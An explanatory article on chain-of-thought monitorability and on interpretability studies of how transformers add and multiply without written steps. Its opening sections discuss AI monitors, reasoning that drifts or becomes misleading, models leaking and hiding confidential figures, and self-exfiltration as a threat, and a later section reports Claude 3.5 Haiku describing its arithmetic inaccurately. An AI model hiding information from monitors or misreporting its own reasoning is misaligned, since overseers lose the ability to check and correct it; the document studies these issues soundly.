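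None of the three tests works on the distilled addition student, because it writes no text to remove, reword or replace. They might be more useful while a developer is still removing the steps, as in the gradual method of Deng and colleagues. A fall in necessity or substantivity could then be a sign that the remaining steps had stopped mattering.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues urged developers in 2025 not to lose readable reasoning by accident. They argue that the most severe harms from AI, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of a company's control, probably require extended planning. Since a long enough plan has to pass through the chain of thought, an automated monitor could flag it before the model carries it out. They recommend monitoring as one layer of protection among several, because some dangerous acts may need little reasoning.

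They also list ways developers could lose it. Training that rewards only correct answers might let the text drift away from normal English. Rewarding the text for looking good might make it misleading. A penalty on length might make a model skip important steps, and a strong enough penalty could have much the same effect as stepwise internalisation. New architectures might remove the need to write anything.

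They advise developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. But they think a developer could reasonably use process supervision if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

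Developers have largely endorsed the goal. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for common standards and for monitorability to be a key measure in deployment decisions. The DeepMind Institute, part of Google DeepMind, has published an essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan that urges developers to preserve the ability to see a model's reasoning. Shah and Dragan also contributed to the 2025 paper.

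OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use Astra's chain of thought. In its tests, a second model read the chain of thought and tried to work out what Astra had done. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out evidence the monitor needed. Sometimes Astra wrote almost nothing. When it wrote at length, most of the gap between how well monitors did with Astra and with Sol closed.

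*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats missing information as a particularly serious failure. A better monitor may be able to interpret obscure text, but it can't extract information from a chain of thought that adds nothing to the prompt. A fully distilled model is the extreme case because it writes no chain of thought at all.

Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, though, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitors did better with Astra partly because it hid them less skilfully.

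OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argued that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, and it extended its monitoring to all of Astra's external use that involves tools. It also promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, and said it would give more details of its approach in the following months. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. OpenAI followed that part of the paper's advice by reporting this change.

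OpenAI doesn't expect the trend to reverse by itself. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can also do more without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can increase the model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. These abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

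Other companies report milder versions of the problem. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic had raised concerns about its most powerful models. All three published figures on how much the chain of thought helps a monitor, but none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Because each company measures differently, outsiders can't easily compare their results. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the architecture.

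They also describe a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author of the 2025 paper, and his colleagues. Developers would report each model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. This would reveal architectural changes that let a model do more computation in its hidden states. It would probably miss the kind of distillation in the addition experiment, which left the architecture unchanged and taught the network to do more with the depth it already had.

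## Can an addition procedure be read from a network that writes no steps?

No published study has examined the internals of the distilled T5 student, but researchers have studied those of other networks that add without writing any steps. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, by Philip Quirke, Clement Neo and Fazl Barez, gives the most complete account. It describes an exact procedure in small transformers that do only arithmetic, and its 2026 revision adds causal tests of the hardest part, carrying a 1 across several digits. The procedures found in general language models are less orderly.

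### A fault found by looking inside

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) first studied a one-layer network that added five-digit numbers. For most answer digits, the network combines information from three neighbouring columns. One attention head supplies the sum of that digit's own column. A second head detects whether the next column to the right sums to at least 10 or to exactly 9, and a third detects whether the column after that sums to at least 10.

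This is enough for 45 + 55, where the carry from the units has to cross one column that adds up to 9, but not for 445 + 555 = 1000, where it has to cross two. When the network computes the thousands digit, it doesn't use the units, which determine whether that digit is 0 or 1. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would fail on sums like this, and tests confirmed it.

The mechanism also predicts roughly how often the network fails. In random five-digit sums, a carry has to cross two or more such columns about 1.35% of the time (3 × 0.45 × 0.1²). When Quirke, Neo and Barez later trained a one-layer network of the same kind, it got 1.26% of a million questions wrong. That is close to the prediction if the questions were random, which the paper does not specify. An outsider can check this procedure as well as read it, because it predicts which sums the network will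 get wrong.

### A carry with three values

Adding a second layer fixed the fault, but adding attention heads or more training examples with long carries did not. In the larger networks, Quirke, Neo and Barez found a procedure that works from left to right, the order in which a language model processes and generates text.

For each column, the network computes two things. One is the digit sum modulo 10, which means the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 6 gives 3. The other is a carry status:

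- 0 if the digits add up to 8 or less, so the column cannot produce a carry
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so it certainly produces one
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to exactly 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one

The units column is never uncertain, because nothing can carry into it. A rule called TriAdd then combines the status X of one column with the status Y of the columns to its right:

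TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

An uncertain column takes its value from the first certain column to its right. Each answer digit is the column's digit sum plus the carry from the right, modulo 10.

The sum 36,447 + 28,556 = 65,003 has two uncertain columns in a row:

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 + 2 | 6 + 8 | 4 + 5 | 4 + 5 | 7 + 6 |
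| Digit sum modulo 10 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Carry status | 0 | 1 | U | U | 1 |
| Carry produced, once resolved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For the hundreds, TriAdd first combines U with the U of the tens, which gives U. It then combines this U with the 1 of the units, which gives 1. If the first number were 36,442 instead, the units would add up to 8, both uncertain columns would resolve to 0, and the answer would be 64,998.

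The school method produces the same digit sums and final carries, so a probe that found the correct carries in a network's hidden states couldn't show which method the network used. The methods differ in the uncertain status, which someone working from the right never needs because they already know the carry into each column.

### Evidence that the networks use it

Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or three layers. Sixteen only added, seven only subtracted and 23 did both. In tests of a million questions, 29 networks (13 adders, two subtractors and 14 mixed networks) made fewer than ten errors per million on each operation they had learned. As with the T5 student, memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because each network was trained on at most 4 million of at least 10 billion possible questions.

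The procedure came from studying networks that already added well. To test how widely it applied, Quirke, Neo and Barez wrote a program that searches a network for nodes that could carry out each part of the procedure. A node is an attention head or an MLP at one token position. To qualify, it must draw on the right digits, sit at a position where those digits are available, and come after any nodes whose results it needs. Ablating it must also have the predicted effect. All 27 accurate networks that could add contained the full set of parts in a workable order, which the researchers call a shared circuit skeleton.

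A search for expected parts might also succeed in a network that adds some other way, so those parts need to be tested alone. In one five-digit network, Quirke, Neo and Barez kept the 48 of 152 nodes on their map and replaced each other node's output with its average. The network retained 0.94 of its accuracy, compared with 0.00 when random sets of 48 nodes were kept. In a harsher test, which replaced the other nodes' outputs with values from different questions, the network retained 0.62 with the mapped nodes. The unmapped nodes must therefore contribute to the addition, or at least be able to disrupt it.

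Even with a score of 0.94, the mapped part alone gets about one sum in 17 wrong, while the complete network gets fewer than one in 100,000 wrong. The map explains how the network normally adds, but it is far too coarse for an auditor to predict the few errors the complete network makes.

The main new material in the revision is a set of patching experiments on four networks, two that only add and two mixed. Suppose a network is about to write the 5 in 65,003, and an experimenter swaps in the carry from a sum where the hundreds produce none. If the network follows the procedure, it should write a 4 instead. In the experiments, swaps that changed only the deciding carry changed only the affected digit, while swaps between sums with the same carry did not change it.

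Quirke, Neo and Barez also fed the networks values part-way between "no carry" and "carry". In networks for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits, the output jumped from one digit to the next at a threshold rather than changing gradually. These networks therefore remove small errors internally, which Nye and colleagues suggested a written carry also does.

The measurements also show that a settled carry appears only when the network reads it to produce an answer digit, whereas in the idealized description every carry is settled by the time the network reaches the equals sign. The delay is two tokens in the five- and six-digit networks and three in the eight-digit ones. An auditor who probed only at the equals sign might have concluded that the network never resolves long carries.

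### What the map missed

The method worked less well on subtraction. The subtraction procedure has the same structure as addition, with borrows in place of carries, and a column is uncertain when its two digits are equal. When Quirke, Neo and Barez kept only the mapped nodes of a six-digit mixed network, it retained 0.89 of its accuracy on addition, but only about 0.5 on subtraction with a positive answer and 0.37 with a negative one. For an eight-digit network, the two subtraction figures were 0.19 and 0.66.

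The missing parts were attention heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow. Several heads in the six-digit network shared this job, so removing any one had little effect, and the search had not marked them as important. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 0.94. Quirke, Neo and Barez could find and repair this gap because they knew the correct answer to every question and had a theory of what the missing nodes should do. An auditor of a less familiar task may lack both the answers and such a theory.

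Networks also differ in which heads do which job. A job that one head does in one network may be done by a different head, or by two heads together, in another. Some networks also compute a plain yes-or-no carry that the procedure doesn't need. A map of one network can therefore guide researchers on what to look for in the next, but they have to search each network anew.

Mixed networks are also harder to interpret because one node may do several jobs. A node that computes 7 + 6 in an addition question may compute 7 − 6 in a subtraction question, so a label based on addition alone would be incomplete. At least one mixed network also uses a rule of thumb alongside an exact procedure. It uses a first digit of 8 or 9 in the question as evidence that the answer to a subtraction will be positive, which is likely but not certain.

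Quirke, Neo and Barez list further limits. They patched only four networks, and several results come from a single training run. In the largest networks, they could not establish with probes where the running carry comes from. They don't know whether any single head selects the column that decides a carry.

An independent study, Kruthoff's *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (2024), supports the broad picture. Kruthoff trained two-layer networks on three-digit sums. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, treating a sum of 9 as a special case. Attention in the second layer determines where a carry is needed, and the final MLP adds it. When Kruthoff ablated that MLP, the networks still got at least 90% of digits right in sums without carries. Where a digit needed a carry, accuracy fell to 14% or less, and adding 1 by hand corrected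 nearly all the mistakes. However, the procedure did not work on six-digit sums until he added some longer examples to the training.

### Trained on answers, not distilled

Quirke, Neo and Barez trained all these networks directly on questions and answers, without a scratch-pad. The networks started from random weights, except for some of the mixed networks, which started from an addition network trained in the same way. The researchers deliberately included known hard cases, such as sums with columns altered to add up to 9, in about 60% of the training data.

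Their results therefore show that a network can hold an exact and largely readable addition procedure without writing any steps, but not that distillation produces one. Long carries are rare in random sums like those Snell and colleagues describe, so learning the uncertain status would have helped the T5 student much less. The student also gets about one sum in 20 wrong, whereas the shared skeleton was found in networks that almost never fail. The student may not contain a complete procedure.

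The student also had a different starting point, because it inherited weights from a teacher that wrote out its sums from right to left. Some evidence suggests that inherited mechanisms can survive further training. Quirke, Neo and Barez copied an addition network into a larger one and trained the result on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one trained network, 42 of the 48 inherited nodes still took part in addition, and 40 had a role in subtraction with positive answers. The T5 student may likewise have kept parts of its teacher's column addition, but this would have to be tested on the student itself.

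Finding the three-valued procedure in a distilled student would not show that the procedure came from the scratch-pad, because other networks learn it from answers alone.

### Rough and exact paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A general language model learns to add as one small part of learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They broke its hidden states into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable kind of input, and worked out which features affect which others.

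They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes only the last digit, but exactly. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The paths as traced contain no separate step for the carry, because the estimated sum already accounts for it.

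When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, then wrote that it "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model's description did not match the traced computation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. This is a single case, but it shows that a model that no longer writes its steps may describe them inaccurately when asked afterwards.

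Lindsey and colleagues also ran a causal test on one of the traced features outside plain arithmetic. The feature for 6 + 9 is active when the model predicts the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature controls the last digit.

Anthropic estimates that using this kind of tracing to understand one prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, and that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Seeing how the model adds 36 and 59 also doesn't show where it will fail on longer sums.

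### Two accounts of the same model

For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, there are two competing descriptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that it represents each number as a point on a helix. The coordinates of a number a are

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T describes a dial that makes a full turn every T numbers. On the dial for T = 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the dial for T = 100, they sit at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. This method, called the "Clock" algorithm, needs no columns or carries, which suits GPT-J because each of these numbers is a single token in the model.

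Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix by patching in a number's fitted coordinates instead of its full hidden state. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full state and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. They found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

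They suspect that the MLPs perform the addition itself using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step in the network. They also accept that the Clock could be one of several methods working together. GPT-J correctly answers only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100, so an exact rotation can't fully explain its behaviour.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues, studies GPT-J and three other models and concludes that no single algorithm produces their arithmetic answers. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, and each slightly raises the score of the answers that fit. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues matched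 91% of those neurons to a recognisable type of pattern. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant questions from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest. One describes a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 as a rule of thumb, and the other describes the same neuron as reading the T = 10 dial. But an auditor would expect a rotation to work equally well for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules could fail on any pair.

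Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain those gaps and only partly succeeded. They expected Llama3-8B to fail on questions that matched too few of its rules, but the failed questions matched more rules on average than the successful ones. On the failed questions, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This describes the failures without giving a simple way to predict them, so the mechanism is partly readable but much harder to check than the one-layer network's.

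### A carry held as a fraction

Quirke's networks and Qwen3-4B, a newer language model, both read one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers, a task where each column can receive a carry of 0, 1 or 2. They argue that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down, rather than storing the carry as a whole number.

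The carry potential of a column is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum for the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential of the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. The result is still 1 if the model's estimate is slightly off, but when the true value is close to a whole number, a small error can produce the wrong carry.

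The errors follow this pattern. Wrong carries are common when the potential is near a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. A model with random noise of about 0.05 in the estimate fits the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80).

Long carries are the worst case for this kind of adder. In 36,447 + 28,556, the potential at the thousands is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003. Replacing 36,447 with 36,442 lowers it to 0.998. The two sums need different carries into the thousands, but their potentials differ by only 0.005, a tenth of the noise that Wen and colleagues estimated. At that noise level, the adder would choose the carry little better than chance, though the noise may be lower for two short numbers than for three long ones. The small networks' three-valued carry, by contrast, distinguishes the two cases however many columns that sum to 9 lie between.

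Wen and colleagues tested part of this account by pushing hidden states toward a higher or lower carry. States near a threshold changed the output digit after a smaller push than states far from one. They also used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential, and overrode the model's digit when it was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. In a version that overrode digits more readily and used the true carry instead of the probe's estimate, the share reached 96.0%, which suggests that the carry is the main source of error.

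They take the correction as evidence that the model often holds the right information even when it writes the wrong digit. That is plausible, but they trained the probes on the true values, and a probe can do some of the calculation itself. They acknowledge that they haven't located the full circuit.

Their account offers a way to learn about the distilled T5 student from its mistakes alone. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network can only lose a carry, because it treats a distant carry as absent. A model that rounds a noisy estimate should sometimes lose a carry near a threshold and sometimes add one that isn't due. If the student's wrong answers included sums like 36,442 + 28,556 = 65,998, which has one carry too many, missing distant carries could not explain all its errors.

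## What does an internalised multiplication procedure look like inside?

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used Deng and colleagues' stepwise internalisation to train a multiplication network small enough to study one attention head at a time. The network first learned to write out its steps and then to work without them, unlike any of the addition networks whose internals researchers have examined.

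### Removing the steps

Let x be the question, z₁ to z_m the tokens of the scratch-pad, and y the answer. At training step t, Deng and colleagues drop the first s(t) tokens of the scratch-pad and minimise

−log P(y, z_{s(t)+1}, …, z_m | x)

This loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the remaining steps and the answer. Once s(t) reaches m, no steps are left and the loss becomes −log P(y | x), the same loss as in training on questions and answers alone. The difference between the results of the two kinds of training must therefore come from the weights that the earlier stages produced.

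The number of removed tokens follows a fixed schedule:

s(t) = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋

Here T is the number of training steps in one pass through the data, and Δ is the number of tokens removed per pass. With Δ = 8, removing the 246 scratch-pad tokens of a nine-digit multiplication takes about 31 passes.

Each removal changes the loss abruptly, which can destabilise training. To counter this, Deng and colleagues use removal smoothing, which adds a random offset o to the number of removed tokens, with probability proportional to exp(−4o). The offset is 0 about 98% of the time, but the exceptions give the model a little practice at the next stage before it begins. They also reset the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after every removal, because its statistics from earlier updates become misleading when the loss changes.

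On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy collapsed and never fully recovered when training left out either device or removed 16 tokens per pass. Even the full method is unreliable. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, only one produced a model that learned to multiply without written steps.

Removing tokens from the right-hand end also worked much worse than removing them from the left. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, so a model that loses the last steps first has to do their work in the few positions between the end of the scratch-pad and the start of the answer. When the first steps are removed first, the model can spread their work over all the positions of the question.

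Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, found the same asymmetry on a different task, finding the remainder when the sum of a sequence of numbers is divided by 3, 5 or 7. Removal from the left succeeded in about a third of runs and removal from the right in none. They offer another explanation. As steps disappear, the network has to do more of the calculation in a single jump. Removal from the left keeps that jump just after the question, while removal from the right moves it at every stage. Neither group tested its explanation separately.

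Training can remove several scratch-pad tokens at once if the removal follows the structure of the calculation. In the odd-or-even task of *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, with eight relevant bits, training removes four intermediate results together and then two more, leaving only the answer. This takes three stages, whereas removing tokens one at a time would take seven.

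### What the models could still do

The main results of Deng and colleagues come from GPT-2 Small, which was already an old model in 2024.

| Digits in each number | Trained only on answers | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

When multiplying nine-digit numbers, the model that no longer wrote out its steps was 11 times as fast as the one that did. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not internalise the whole scratch-pad, but a version that still wrote part of it got more than 70% of answers right and was four times as fast as the model that wrote it in full.

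Grade-school word problems were harder to internalise. Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after the steps were removed and 38% when trained only on answers. Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored 74% with steps but 31% after their removal, barely above the 28% it scored when trained only on answers.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their models "lose interpretable intermediate steps". They suggest that probes might recover some of them from the hidden states.

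A model can also stay accurate on familiar questions while getting worse on unfamiliar ones. Tsilivis and colleagues trained models on inputs drawn evenly from all possible numbers, then tested them on inputs that favoured larger numbers. Models that wrote their steps did almost as well as before. Models whose steps were being removed did worse on the unfamiliar inputs as more tokens disappeared, even when they stayed accurate on familiar ones. This suggests a model can replace the written procedure with a narrower one during the removal. Deng and colleagues tested only on problems like those in training.

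### An earlier method whose steps stopped being readable

Stepwise internalisation replaced a more complicated method from the year before. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) first trained a student to answer using selected hidden states from a teacher that was writing out its steps. They then trained a third model, the emulator, to predict those states from the question alone. Finally, they connected the emulator to the student and trained the two together to give correct answers.

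With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit multiplication. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers instead of 12, reached 96% on five digits.

For word problems, the researchers had trained the emulator to label each predicted state with the token the teacher was writing at that point, so they could translate its internal steps back into text. Before the final stage, the text resembled real working. For one problem, it correctly read 10\*2=20 and 10+20=30. The final stage roughly doubled accuracy, to 22%, but made the labels nonsensical. The text for four different problems began with "rewrite HELP", followed by unrelated word fragments.

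The labels were readable because training rewarded the emulator for matching the teacher's words. Once training rewarded only correct answers, nothing kept the labels tied to the steps. The new states might still have contained the intermediate values in some other form, but Deng and colleagues did not probe for them.

### Intermediate values in a word-problem model

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, did use probes, on the Mistral model from which Deng and colleagues had removed the steps. The test problems were short chains of equations:

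E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1

The model had to give A at once. Yu trained a separate probe for every layer and every intermediate value, reading from the last token before the answer. Each value's probe began to succeed at about the layer where the previous value's probe had become accurate, as if the model were working through the chain from lower layers to higher ones.

Reversing the order of the equations, so that A = B − 1 came first, cut accuracy on three-step problems from 78.2% to 13.7%, and the probes could then find only the starting value. The models that Yu allowed to write out their steps still got nearly everything right. The internal procedure therefore depended on how the problem was laid out.

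The model's failures are consistent with the probe readings, which is some evidence that the model uses the probed values, but Yu did not alter those values to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The steps also don't have to run in successive layers, since Tsilivis and colleagues sometimes got single-layer networks to internalise a whole chain.

### The running value

Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case in which removing the scratch-pad gradually works and ordinary training fails. They settled on four-digit multiplication and a transformer with two layers of four attention heads each, which they trained from random weights. The scratch-pad had 46 tokens, and they removed eight at each pass through the data. After 13 passes the network got all 1,000 test products right.

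An identical network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% of answers right, and so did one with 12 layers. These networks got about 80% of individual digits right. They learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never learned most of the middle ones.

The middle digits are hardest because they depend on the most information. Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ is the units digit of the first number and b₀ that of the second. Column k of the answer collects every product aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. Bai and colleagues call this total ĉ ("c-hat"):

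ĉ_k = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The answer digit is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the carry to the next column is ĉ_k divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 4 | | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| 12 × 30 | 3 | 6 | | 360 |
| Column total | 3 | 10 | 8 | |
| Carry received | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| ĉ | 4 | 10 | 8 | |
| Answer digit | 4 | 0 | 8 | |

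In a product of two four-digit numbers, ĉ can be as high as 350. It summarises everything a network needs from the columns so far, so a network that tracks ĉ can produce the current digit and move on to the next.

Two tests suggest that the network whose written steps were removed tracks ĉ, or something close to it. In the first, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how the scores of the answer digits changed. In this network, the scores responded to the question digits they should depend on. In the network trained only on answers, the scores of the middle answer digits did not respond to some of those question digits.

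The second test trained a linear probe to predict ĉ from the hidden state halfway through the second layer. The probe's average error was far smaller in the successful network than in the failed one. This shows that the approximate size of ĉ is easy to read. It is weaker evidence that the exact value can be read, and an error of 1 in ĉ changes the answer digit.

### Storing and fetching the products

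The attention heads show how the network could assemble ĉ. The network reads both numbers and then writes the answer, each starting with the units digit. In the first layer, once digits of both numbers are available, each head attends to just one pair of digits at each position, so the network can store information about that pair in the hidden state there. In the second layer, heads attend back to the positions that hold the pairs needed for ĉ.

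Take the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015. Bai and colleagues traced the heads involved in this digit, averaging over 1,000 products. Filling in the numbers gives:

| Where the network stores the pair | Digits in the pair | Product | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit of 5015 | 3 and 5 | 15 | Hundreds |
| Hundreds digit of 5015 | 3 and 1 | 3 | Hundreds |
| Hundreds digit of 5015 | 1 and 0 | 0 | Hundreds |
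| First digit of the answer | 3 and 5 | 15 | Tens |
| First digit of the answer | 1 and 1 | 1 | Tens |

The three products in the hundreds column add up to 18. The two in the tens column add up to 16, which carries a 1. So ĉ is 19, and the hundreds digit is 9.

Bai and colleagues call the branching links between the answer, the stored products and the original digits an attention tree. They found a suitable tree for each of the eight answer digits. Some products are stored at positions that seem odd, such as the first digit of the answer, so an auditor who searched for a product only next to the digits that form it could miss it.

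Attention patterns show where information can travel, but not what the network does with it. Bai and colleagues report no activation patching or ablation of the stores. In a patching test on 12 × 34, replacing the stored pair 2 and 3 with 3 and 3 should raise the tens column from 10 to 13 and change the answer from 408 to 438.

### How the network represents digits

When a head looks at two digits, its output is roughly a weighted sum of two vectors:

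head output ≈ α × A + (1 − α) × B

A and B are the vectors for the two digits, and α is the share of attention that goes to the first. If A and B each take ten values, the outputs form ten clusters of ten points, and each cluster has the same shape as the overall arrangement of the clusters. The outputs form a Minkowski sum, which is the set made by adding every member of one set to every member of another. Bai and colleagues saw the clusters when they plotted the heads' outputs in three dimensions.

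The paper describes these sums as the network's way of representing partial products. The sum of the vectors for 3 and 5 identifies the pair but does not yet represent their product, 15. A later, non-linear part of the network, most likely an MLP, has to do the multiplication, and the analysis does not isolate that step.

The digits themselves follow a pattern similar to the dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. Bai and colleagues could approximate the network's representation of a digit n with six terms:

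1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5) and (−1)ⁿ

The last term separates even digits from odd ones. The two terms with a period of 5 arrange the five digits in each group as a pentagon. Plotted in three dimensions, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, and no such shape is visible in the failed network.

The six terms explain 99% of the variance in the final hidden states, 95% in the output weights of the last MLP and 84% in the vectors for the input digits. Six terms would explain about 56% of the variance even in ten random numbers. The fit to the final states is still strong against that baseline, but the fit to the input vectors is less impressive than 84% suggests. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining frequencies, but this provides no evidence because the full set has ten terms and can fit any ten numbers.

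The code describes how the network stores digits but doesn't determine how it combines them, so an auditor could know all six coefficients without knowing how the network gets from 3 and 5 to 15.

### Comparing the procedure with the deleted text

The deleted text multiplied row by row. For 8331 × 5015, with the digits put back in their normal order, it contained these values before the answer:

- 8331 × 5 = 41,655
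- 8331 × 10 = 83,310, for a running sum of 124,965
- 8331 × 0 = 0, which leaves the running sum at 124,965
- 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000

The network appears to work column by column. Its eight values of ĉ, from the units column upwards, should be 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. None of these is a step in the text.

Both methods need the same 16 single-digit products. These are the part of the calculation that survived most clearly, even though the scratch-pad never showed them. For example, the model wrote 41,655 without writing 5 × 1, 5 × 3, 5 × 3 and 5 × 8. Both methods also keep a running total, but the scratch-pad added up whole rows, while ĉ adds up one column and a carry. The scratch-pad didn't show carries either.

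Regrouping by column instead of row suits a model that answers directly, because it has to produce one answer digit per pass and each digit depends on a column. With a scratch-pad, the model worked through the rows one at a time, but now its first layer can pair up many digits in parallel as it reads the question.

An auditor who kept a copy of the old scratch-pad and searched the hidden states for 48 and 360, the row totals in 12 × 34, might find neither and wrongly conclude that the network had no readable procedure. Bai and colleagues didn't probe for the row totals, so the network may also hold those. They found ĉ by working out mathematically what a digit-by-digit answer requires, rather than by searching for numbers written in the scratch-pad.

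### Teaching the running value directly

If the missing ingredient in ordinary training is ĉ, then teaching the network to track ĉ should be enough, without any scratch-pad. Bai and colleagues tested this by attaching a small linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and adding a second term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (readout − ĉ)²

The average runs over the two heads and the eight answer digits, and λ is the weight of the extra term. With this term, the two-layer network scored 99%, up from less than 1% with ordinary training.

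This result supports the view that ordinary training fails because it doesn't find the running value, not because the network is too small. It is weaker evidence about the network that lost its scratch-pad, because teaching one network to use ĉ doesn't prove that another uses it. The new network did develop a similar attention tree, but it also had a head that attended to all the digits needed for an answer digit at once. Two networks of the same size can therefore multiply almost perfectly using partly different procedures.

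As with the three-valued carry in addition, finding an attention tree would not show that a network had ever written its steps.

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies, where an answer digit depends on many distant digits of the question. Wei (2026) disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a transformer, not from multiplication itself. On a two-dimensional grid of partial products, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A 321-parameter network that repeatedly applies the same local rule, trained on binary numbers of up to 6 bits, made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

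The comparison is uneven because Wei's grid already contains all the partial products at the start, and training supplies the correct next state at every step. Transformers given the same grid failed when they had to repeat the step many times. Language models also read text in a line, so they do face the obstacle that Bai and colleagues describe. But if Wei is right, the stores and the tree reflect the layout as much as multiplication itself, and a different layout could lead to a different procedure.

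### A causal test in another network

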